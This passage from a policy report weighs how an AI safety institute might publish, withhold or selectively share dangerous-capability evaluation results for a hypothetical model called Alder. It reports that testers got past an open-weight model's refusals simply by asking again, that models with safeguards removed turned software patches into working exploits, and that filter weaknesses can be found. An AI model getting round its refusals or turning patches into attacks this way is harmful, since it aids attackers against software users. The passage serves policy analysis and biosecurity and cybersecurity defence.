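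No such system existed, and nobody managed to build one in time. Officials would have had to settle who qualified in dozens of countries, who would decide and how to stop recipients from passing the details on. Export controls generally exempt research that scientists intend to publish, but details withheld from publication could lose that exemption and need licences to cross borders. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured eventual publication in full, partly because they saw no practical way to set up restricted sharing quickly.

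The board met again in March to consider revised papers and new information. The revisions made it clearer that the ferrets infected through the air with Fouchier's virus had not died. The board also heard that the details could help health officials watch for dangerous mutations in wild viruses. It voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the main content of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

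The episode shows that officials can't rely on creating a system for restricted sharing after an alarming result arrives. For Alder, CAISI would need the forms, the legal authority and a list of cleared reviewers before it ran the test. The episode does not prove that restricted sharing was the wrong idea, because the board changed its view of the danger as well as of the practical options.

### Proposals for AI evaluations

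Evaluators already get different amounts of access to AI models, usually through private negotiations with developers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three standard levels that combine access to a model with information about it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own tests | When it might suit |
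|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers | Brief assertions about the results | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also see some of the model's internal workings and retrain it on chosen data | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | A large jump in ability |
| AL3 | Full access to its internal workings | Full reports, transcripts and tests of the safeguards | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

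Evaluators with more access are less likely to miss a dangerous ability or overestimate one, but they also have more to leak. An evaluator who tests safeguards learns how to defeat them, and one who works for several companies may unintentionally carry trade secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues propose reducing these risks with temporary accounts, records of every file opened, on-site reading rooms and non-disclosure agreements.

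The proposal's third column could also guide CAISI in sharing the Alder file, although the proposal is mainly about people who test a model and the virologist only wants to read test results. An insurer might need only a brief assurance that the developer's results agreed with CAISI's. A statistician would need the methods and sample sizes, and only a biosecurity specialist would need the transcripts.

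*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) suggests a simpler division between governments and everyone else. Developers would send approved government bodies detailed results for a model with and without its safeguards. In the United States, keeping those results from the public would require a suitable FOIA exemption. The public would at least learn whether the model had crossed set thresholds. Bowen and colleagues criticised Meta for reducing its published findings on weapons risks from Llama 3.1 to one vague sentence.

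Developers have also begun to share some information with each other. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an agreement to exchange information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities. A member that found a way past its filters could warn the others without alerting attackers. The agreement doesn't cover anyone outside the group, including small developers and most Chinese ones. Competition law may also limit how much rivals can tell each other about unreleased models.

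Some test sets are already shared only with chosen recipients. The Virology Capabilities Test, which a team led by the non-profit SecureBio introduced in 2025, contains 322 questions about problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists scored 22.1% on average on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. The team published these results and example questions but shared the full set only with selected AI developers and researchers. Several developers have since reported their models' scores.

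This gives the public a useful finding without giving attackers the test. But most readers can't check whether the questions are good, and if the questions leaked into a model's training data, the only sign might be a surprisingly high score.

### The chance of a leak

Suppose each of a file's 50 recipients has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 keep it secret is 0.99^50, or about 61%, which leaves about a 39% chance of at least one leak.

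| Recipients | If each has a 1% chance of leaking | If each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |

Whether 39% is acceptable depends on the harm and on what the recipients can do with the file. If publishing the file would cause $500 million in expected harm, sharing it with 50 people would cause about $197 million on the same assumptions. The first recipient adds $5 million, so CAISI should share the file with her only if she is likely to do at least that much good. The 51st would add only about $3 million, because the file may already have leaked, so caution matters most for the first few recipients.

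Leaks are not always independent, because recipients often use the same software and one flaw can expose them all. In 2023 hackers attacked the file-transfer program MOVEit and stole data from many of the organisations that used it. If all 50 recipients read the file in one secure system, and a 1% chance of a break-in were the only risk, the total chance of a leak would be 1%, but everything in that system would depend on its security.

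Recipients also differ in how likely they are to leak. If 49 recipients each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and the 50th has a 20% chance, the overall chance of a leak is about 24%, and refusing the 50th cuts it to about 5%. A careful check can therefore reduce the risk more than a strict limit on numbers, if officials can recognise the careless applicant, which is hard to do from a form.

If each recipient's 1% risk of leaking the file is yearly, at least one of 50 recipients will almost certainly leak it within ten years. CAISI could require recipients to return or destroy the file when their work ends. It could also mark each copy differently to trace leaks, which might make recipients more careful.

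### Who gets in

Officials could favour companies that support the government, and developers could favour evaluators who are unlikely to embarrass them. The US government keeps its trusted-partner lists secret, which makes such favouritism hard to detect. Written criteria, reasons for every refusal, and a public log of applications and decisions would help. The agency could add sensitive names to the log after a delay.

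An appeal is most useful when someone outside the office that made the decision hears it. FERC's general counsel belongs to the same agency, so the right to go to court afterwards is important. CAISI could also let an outside panel decide requests from people who have criticised it.

Critics and small groups may lose out even if nobody means to exclude them. An engineer with a specific project can easily explain why she needs a file, but a critic who suspects a mistake may not know what he will find. NIH requires applicants to have an institution, which excludes people who work alone. In 2025 NIH also barred institutions in China, Russia and several other countries from its controlled databases, which kept out scientists who had done nothing wrong. A large company can meet detailed computer-security requirements more easily than a three-person charity can.

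Reading rooms avoid some of these problems because the agency pays for the security. CAISI could offer a secure remote workspace to people who can't travel. For moderately sensitive records, it could follow EPA's approach of asking visitors to identify themselves and limiting how much they see, without making them prove a need. It could reserve FERC's stricter test for transcripts and filter weaknesses.

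People also can't apply for a record they don't know exists. A public catalogue that described each evaluation and listed the parts available on request would let the virologist find the Alder questions.

### What recipients may say

A non-disclosure agreement that protects a dangerous detail can also silence an evaluator who has found a serious problem. Under FERC's standard terms, recipients may discuss protected information only with other authorised people. Someone who discovered a dangerous mistake in a grid analysis might be able to tell FERC but not the towns at risk. FERC offers a separate agreement for the media, but a journalist still has to decide whether seeing the information is worth promising not to publish it.

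An agreement could instead list the details that the recipient must protect and leave her free to publish her conclusions. The virologist could then say, without revealing the questions, that 20 of Alder's 150 answers were marked incorrectly. CAISI could have a fixed period to check her draft for dangerous details, after which she could publish. METR's right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted its report provides part of this protection.

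Evaluators also need to be able to report lawbreaking to a regulator. California's SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation, so for now a contract would have to. A promise not to cut off an evaluator's access after a critical report would be especially valuable, because many evaluators depend on developers for future work.

### Cost and delay

Handling requests with an office the size of FERC's would cost about 2% of CAISI's $10 million yearly budget. But if CAISI received as many requests as New York's grid operator does, and each cost as much to process as one of FERC's, the total would be $5 million to $9 million. Many requests would be routine and cost less. CAISI could also save time by using standard agreements and, as FERC does, accepting an applicant's identity check for the rest of the calendar year.

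Outside evaluations burden developers as well. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations, but evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer reviews take up staff time and may delay a release, and that the model may change while evaluators are testing it. They suggest a dedicated contact at each company and common standards to reduce the time spent negotiating.

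Even a quick review would be too slow for some results. If attackers were already using one of the three ways past Alder's filters, other developers would need to know that day. CAISI could clear one security contact at each developer in advance and send urgent warnings to all of them at once, including those at companies that had never asked for results.

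## Where the three positions part, and what the evidence shows

People who care equally about openness and safety can still disagree about releasing the Alder file because they expect different consequences. They differ on four questions of fact: whether attackers would learn anything new from a result, how long it would stay secret if it were withheld, whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it, and whether outsiders can check an agency's reasons for withholding it.

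### What an attacker could learn by trying the model

The more often attackers can learn things from evaluation results that they could not discover by using the model, the stronger the case for withholding a whole category and the weaker the case for publication. Recipient review makes sense only if some parts of a record help attackers far more than others and officials can tell which.

When anyone can download a model, a would-be hacker can learn most of what a tester learns. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests of two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in which safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. One long attack on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker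 could make ten attempts with either model for under $500. The attacker would also know straight away whether an attack had worked.

Biology differs in that last respect, because checking a model's advice may take weeks in a laboratory. Scores by topic could save an attacker some of that time, even if he can run the model on his own computer. The argument that attackers can try the model themselves is therefore much stronger for hacking results than for Alder's.

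Safeguards on models sold online limit what users can learn by trying them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its public models, with their safeguards off, could turn software patches into working attacks, though less often than Mythos Preview could. An ordinary customer could not easily have discovered this. An attacker who can get past the safeguards needs the report less, because he can try the model himself, but one who can't yet do so may still decide after reading it that a jailbreak is worth the effort.

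Testers may also get more out of a model than attackers can. Barnett and Thiergart note that testers can retrain a model specifically to do dangerous tasks. This advantage lasts only while the developer keeps the weights secure, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers could match a well-funded government. But a government that stole Alder's weights would probably learn more by experimenting with them than by reading CAISI's report.

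Only the developer and its testers can try an unreleased model, so any published result tells outsiders something new. Outsiders can't misuse the model yet either, so only three groups might benefit: competitors, thieves deciding whether to steal the model, and attackers who can apply the same idea with another model. The announcement of Mythos Preview shows that the third group matters. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, the company Aisle replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. The examples gave Aisle some idea where to look, and attackers could have used them the same way. However, the episode also suggests that part of the danger already existed in public models.

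An uplift study could test the value of a record directly. Researchers would give two groups of novices the same model and the same harmless laboratory problems, but show only one group the model's scores by topic. With about 100 people in each group, the study would have a four in five chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 40% to 60%. If the scores made no difference, the best argument for withholding them would be much weaker.

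Nobody knows whether a published system card has ever helped someone misuse a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns that some details could help malicious users, but the warning cites no actual case. Developers are in the best position to check, since they could search their records for users who pasted in text from a system card, or who turned to a dangerous topic soon after a card described the model as good at it.

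If investigators checked 60 system cards and found no misuse, that would be only mildly reassuring, because the true rate could still be almost 5% per card, using the usual 95% confidence limit. They would also miss anyone who had used a card to choose a downloadable model, because developers can't see how people use such models.

### How long secrecy lasts

A permanent ban on releasing a finding protects little if outsiders will soon discover it themselves. Recipient review can work with a much shorter period of secrecy if the chosen recipients can act before attackers make the same discovery. Supporters of publication can also accept a delay, but their case for publishing depends on the public losing more from waiting than it gains in protection.

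The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, roughly limits how long it is useful to hide Alder's general level of ability. Once an open-weight model matches Alder, attackers can use that model without any company monitoring them. Researchers measure the lag in several ways. UK AISI used short hacking tasks and longer attacks on simulated networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates it from an index of hacking tests, and a separate Epoch AI analysis covers general ability. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, while Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* offers a broader judgement.

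| Source | Ability | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| Interconnects | General | 6–18 months |

Training to public tests can make models look closer to the leaders than they are. An attacker faces new problems, so the longer lags measured on private tests may be better estimates of how long secrecy lasts. In UK AISI's results, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on the simulated networks, though the institute considers the second comparison weaker because it used fewer tests.

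None of these averages will hold for every skill. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find software flaws. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn flaws into attacks. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks while it worked on safeguards and gave selected security partners early access, so on CyberGym there was no lag beyond that delay.

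A sudden advance could lengthen the lag. UK AISI warned that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It also warned against applying the hacking figures to other abilities, so CAISI can't use them to estimate how long Alder's biology results would stay sensitive.

Even so, the estimates are short compared with many legal periods of secrecy. FERC's five-year term is more than three times the longest estimate in the table, and the exemptions in the state safety laws have no end date.

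Outsiders can also reproduce a particular finding. In July, CAISI and UK AISI each reported that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6. If CAISI had kept its assessment private, readers could have learned much the same thing from UK AISI's. However, the two institutes work closely together and may make similar mistakes.

Software provides a closer parallel to reproducing withheld information. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after fixing a flaw, to protect people who are slow to update. But the repaired code can become public before users receive the update. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each and required only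 one click from the victim.

Anthropic found something similar with Mythos Preview. The model built eight working attacks on its own from 18 Firefox patches. It also built eight from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. An attacker with such a model would often not need the private bug report. But the model failed on more than half of the patches, so keeping the reports private probably still protected some users.

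An agency could measure how long sealing its results keeps them secret by asking outside testers every three months to estimate them from public information and models. Once the estimates fell within the original margin of error, the agency would have little reason to keep the results sealed. It could do this separately for hacking and biology, since a single expiry date might be too late for one and too early for the other.

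### Whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders more

Security researchers have argued for decades over whether to publish software flaws, and some have measured the effects. Those effects favor publication if it makes defenders act fast enough to offset the help it gives attackers, and secrecy if attackers gain more. The case for recipient review depends on whether warning selected defenders first brings most of the benefit without alerting attackers.

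*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) compared attacks on flaws that were secret, published without a patch, or published with one. The researchers used 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, to count attempts to exploit 328 randomly chosen flaws during nine periods between November 2002 and December 2003. Attackers tried to exploit only 44 of them.

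| Method | Effect of publishing a secret flaw | Effect of patching a published flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison, as printed | +0.74 attacks per computer per day | −0.48 |
| Simple comparison, with an apparent error corrected | +0.25 | About 0 |
| Comparison of each flaw with itself over time | +0.11 | +0.17 |

The apparent error is a missing minus sign. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day in one period to 0.28 in the next, but the paper records this change as a rise of 1.96 and includes it in the averages. Correcting the sign removes about two-thirds of the estimated effect of publication. Arora and colleagues preferred the third method anyway, but its estimate of 0.11 could be due to chance, since it is the difference between two estimates with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.09.

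Whether patching appears to increase or reduce attacks depends on the method of analysis. A patch lets users protect themselves, but it also shows attackers where the flaw was. Attackers took an average of 40 days to first attempt to exploit a flaw published without a patch, and 16 days when a patch came with it. In a further analysis that accounted for the passage of time, attacks jumped after publication and then declined, and patching an already public flaw reduced them sharply. The estimated reduction, about 31 attacks per day, is hard to reconcile with data in which even secret flaws averaged about half an attack per day.

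Honeypots record attempts and can't show how much damage a real organisation would have suffered. They also miss attacks on chosen targets. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, instead used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion-detection systems at 960 firms. They compared flaws announced to everyone at once with flaws first reported privately to the software's maker or a security company.

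Immediate publication made attacks start sooner and spread further, but they also ended sooner, and the total number was about the same. In the LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra argued that attackers gave up earlier because defenders had put protections in place earlier. They did not conclude that private reporting was better, but they suggested that publication may do less good when defenders are already overworked, and that weaker or poorer organisations may suffer more of the harm.

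Markets for software flaws provide the evidence for warning a few people first. Companies such as the Zero Day Initiative pay researchers for the flaws they find, so that the software's maker can fix them before the public hears of them. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) studied 13,249 flaws, 345 of which came through these markets. Attackers took longer to exploit those 345 and made fewer attempts overall, but were just as likely to exploit them eventually. The later journal version found that the risk of exploitation fell too.

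This favours recipient review, but many of the flaws that did not reach a market came to light because attackers were already using them, so they might have attracted more attacks however people had reported them. The markets can also leak a secret flaw, because their customers' security systems have to recognise an attack on it. Someone who studies what those systems look for can sometimes work out what the flaw is.

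The biggest change since these studies is how quickly attackers can exploit a published flaw. In 2003 they took an average of 16 days to exploit a newly published and patched flaw. A downloadable model can now build some attacks before the update reaches users. AI also helps defenders. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in February 2026, 14 of them serious, and Mozilla sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Mozilla has since made an exception and released bug reports sooner than usual, saying that other software makers needed to act urgently. Early release is a reasonable risk if those makers will learn more from the reports than attackers will.

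Experts disagree about whether attackers or defenders are winning. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the downloadable model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster. For example, a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. His point would also apply to a published evaluation, since a warning helps a hospital only if it has the staff and money to respond.

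The comparison with software works best for the last row of the Alder record, weaknesses in safeguards. If Alder runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can repair its filters for every user at once, much as a browser maker does with an update. It can't do this for downloaded copies. The comparison fails for the transcripts, because vaccines and treatments can take years to develop and attackers might use a published method long before any defence existed.

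The software studies also average over many small attacks. Even if publishing 1,000 flaws did no harm overall, that would give CAISI little evidence about one release that slightly raised the chance of an epidemic. Most of the Alder file also doesn't describe flaws. A score of 63% is closer to a report that attackers have better tools than to a description of a weakness they could exploit.

Developers could test how the timing of publication matters for safeguard weaknesses. After repairing a set of similar weaknesses, they could choose at random which to publish after 30 days and which after 90, then count attempts to use each one on other models and measure how quickly other developers made repairs. For biology results, researchers could check whether laboratories and companies that make DNA to order tightened their checks after a published warning, since they could not measure the effects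 of publication by counting epidemics. If almost none did, the case for publishing such warnings would be weaker.

### Whether outsiders can check a decision to withhold

To check a redacted report, an outsider has to judge whether the result is sound and whether the missing material is dangerous. If neither is possible without publication, the case for publication is stronger. Recipient review needs trustworthy people who can check the report in private. A rule covering a whole category leaves fewer decisions to check, but someone still has to check that the category makes sense.

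The first judgement requires much more than a score. McCaslin and colleagues list 28 things a report on a chemical or biological test should include. Reviewers give one point for meeting a requirement and half a point for partly meeting it. For Alder, the report would have to explain who wrote and who checked the marking key, which version of the model the testers used, what safeguards were on, how many times they ran the test, how they recruited the twelve specialists, and what score they had set beforehand as worrying.

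These details can change how readers should interpret the 63%. With 150 questions, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 71%, well above the specialists' average of 41%. But Alder had ten attempts at each question. If the testers counted its best attempt and gave each specialist only one, the comparison would be unfair, and readers couldn't tell from the two averages alone.

The standard requires developers to publish little dangerous material. A developer has to publish one sample question and answer for each test, and may black out most of it as long as readers can still see how hard the task was. It may leave out the details of how testers got past safeguards if it has shared those details with at least one outside body, such as a government institute. It may also withhold sensitive elicitation methods if an outsider confirms in the published report that they were rigorous.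 McCaslin and colleagues extend this option to any other detail whose release the developer reasonably thinks would be against the public interest.

This lets readers rely on evidence they can't see, but how well it works depends on how independent the outsider is and how precise the statement is. "We reviewed the elicitation methods" would be much less useful than a statement that two virologists had spent three days with the prompts and failed to improve Alder's score. The standard also covers only the reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it fully.

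Ordinary reporting falls far short of this. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a public tool that gathers test results from many sources into one format and flags missing information. It covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, most of them unrelated to weapons. For 96.5% of the combinations of model and test measure, the source left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

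Most of these gaps can't be security measures, because they concern harmless tests. An outsider should therefore not assume that a setting missing from a biology report was left out for safety. Reuel and colleagues let evaluators leave fields empty, which makes the cards easier to adopt, but readers can't tell whether the missing information was withheld or overlooked. A dangerous-capability version could require a reason for each empty field, as a Vaughn index does for each withheld record.

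Readers can sometimes tell that a missing number would be safe to publish. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it reported that security contractors had agreed with 89% of the model's severity ratings for the flaws it found, but not how often the model had reported flaws in sound code. As Schneier on Security points out, nobody can judge how useful the model is without that figure, and an attacker would gain little from an overall rate. The article calls for independent audits and mandatory disclosure of such aggregate figures.

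The second judgement, whether the hidden part is dangerous, usually requires someone to read it. A judge in a FOIA case can read it in private, and the 2025 ruling against the Office of the Director of National Intelligence shows that judges sometimes reject vague explanations. But a judge reading Alder's transcripts could not easily tell a textbook technique from the one tip a novice would need. The court would need its own expert and would see only the records someone had sued over.

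Legislators can review many decisions together and ask whether the policy is sensible as well as lawful. But they may have political reasons to defend or attack an agency, and few of them could assess a virology test without help. An inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within, can see the files without waiting for a lawsuit. The Department of Energy's inspector general examined how FERC had let sensitive grid information leak. The same kind of office could check for excessive withholding by reading a random sample of withheld records.

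Such an audit would also show how often agencies withhold too much. Suppose a panel of cleared experts read 100 randomly chosen refusals and thought that 20 of the records were safe to release. By the panel's standard, the agency's error rate across all its refusals would probably be between about 13% and 29%. Having two panels review the same records separately would show how often experts agree. If they often disagreed, neither the agency nor its critics could claim that the right answer was obvious.

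Cryptography can help with a narrower problem, which is proving later that an agency has not altered or invented a result. The agency takes the record m, adds a long random number r, and calculates a short code:

c = H(r, m)

H is a hash function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The agency publishes the code c on the day of the test and keeps the random number r and the score m private. When it releases them, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the codes match. The random number is necessary because there are few possible scores. Without it, someone could calculate the code for every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

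CAISI could publish a separate code for each part of the Alder record, then reveal the scores without revealing the questions. This would prove that the scores existed when it published the codes and had not changed since, but not that they were accurate or that CAISI had good reason to withhold them. An agency could cheat by publishing codes for several results and later revealing only the convenient one. To prevent this, it would have to list every test in advance and publish exactly one code for each part.

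### The three positions applied to the Alder record

The table shows how a typical supporter of each position would probably treat the file, assuming Alder is sold through its developer's website and no other law has made the results public.

| Part of the record | Categorical withholding | Publication | Recipient review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline finding | Withhold | Publish | Publish |
| Aggregate scores | Withhold | Publish, including scores by topic | Publish the overall score and share topic scores with approved readers |
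| Comparison with experts and other models | Withhold | Publish | Publish the comparison with experts and restrict any detailed ranking of models |
| Description of method | Withhold | Publish | Publish a summary and share the rest with reviewers |
| Elicitation settings | Withhold | Publish the tools, attempts and computing limits, but cut the exact prompts | Publish the same outline and share the prompts with approved testers |
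| Test questions | Withhold | Publish a redacted example | Share the full set with approved specialists |
| Transcripts | Withhold | Withhold all but safe extracts | Let biosecurity specialists read them under supervision |
| Safeguard weaknesses found | Withhold | Announce that they exist and publish details after repair | Warn affected developers at once |

Under all three positions, the full set of questions and the transcripts would stay off the internet. The positions differ on whether anyone outside the government should read them, and the answer depends mostly on the risk of leaks and how useful an outside check would be. A virologist who found errors in the marking key could change the main finding. Fewer people need the transcripts, and each reader would see the most dangerous part of the file.

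Supporters of publication and supporters of recipient review agree on releasing the headline finding, which customers, legislators and other laboratories could use without knowing more. If CAISI published a headline finding for every test, a missing report would no longer reveal anything. The main remaining objection would be that developers might stop cooperating, and only experience would show whether they did.

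Scores by topic are the hardest case. They could help an attacker, but a researcher would need them to see whether Alder's lead over the specialists came from dangerous or harmless subjects. The uplift study described earlier would be especially valuable here. Until someone runs it, an official might publish scores for broad subjects and share more detailed scores privately, though even the broad scores could reveal a weak stage if there were only three or four subjects.

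The comparison with other models raises a similar problem, because it helps attackers as well as buyers choose a model. Publishing the older model's 35% figure is probably safe if that model is no longer on sale. A current ranking of every model by its usefulness for laboratory work would be more dangerous, particularly if it included models that people can download and run without safeguards.

On elicitation, the two more open positions disagree only about whether to publish the exact prompts. An outside expert could confirm that the prompts were good, as McCaslin and colleagues propose, so a supporter of publication could accept some private review. If the prompts were ordinary requests that any user would think of, neither side would have much reason to hide them.

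The argument over safeguard weaknesses is mainly about when to publish them. After Alder's developer repaired its own filters, publication could still endanger other models with the same fault. CAISI could ask the developers of those models to confirm their repairs. It could also set a final date for publication, so that one slow company could not keep the details secret forever. That would not work if a vulnerable model's weights were already public, because nobody could repair every copy.
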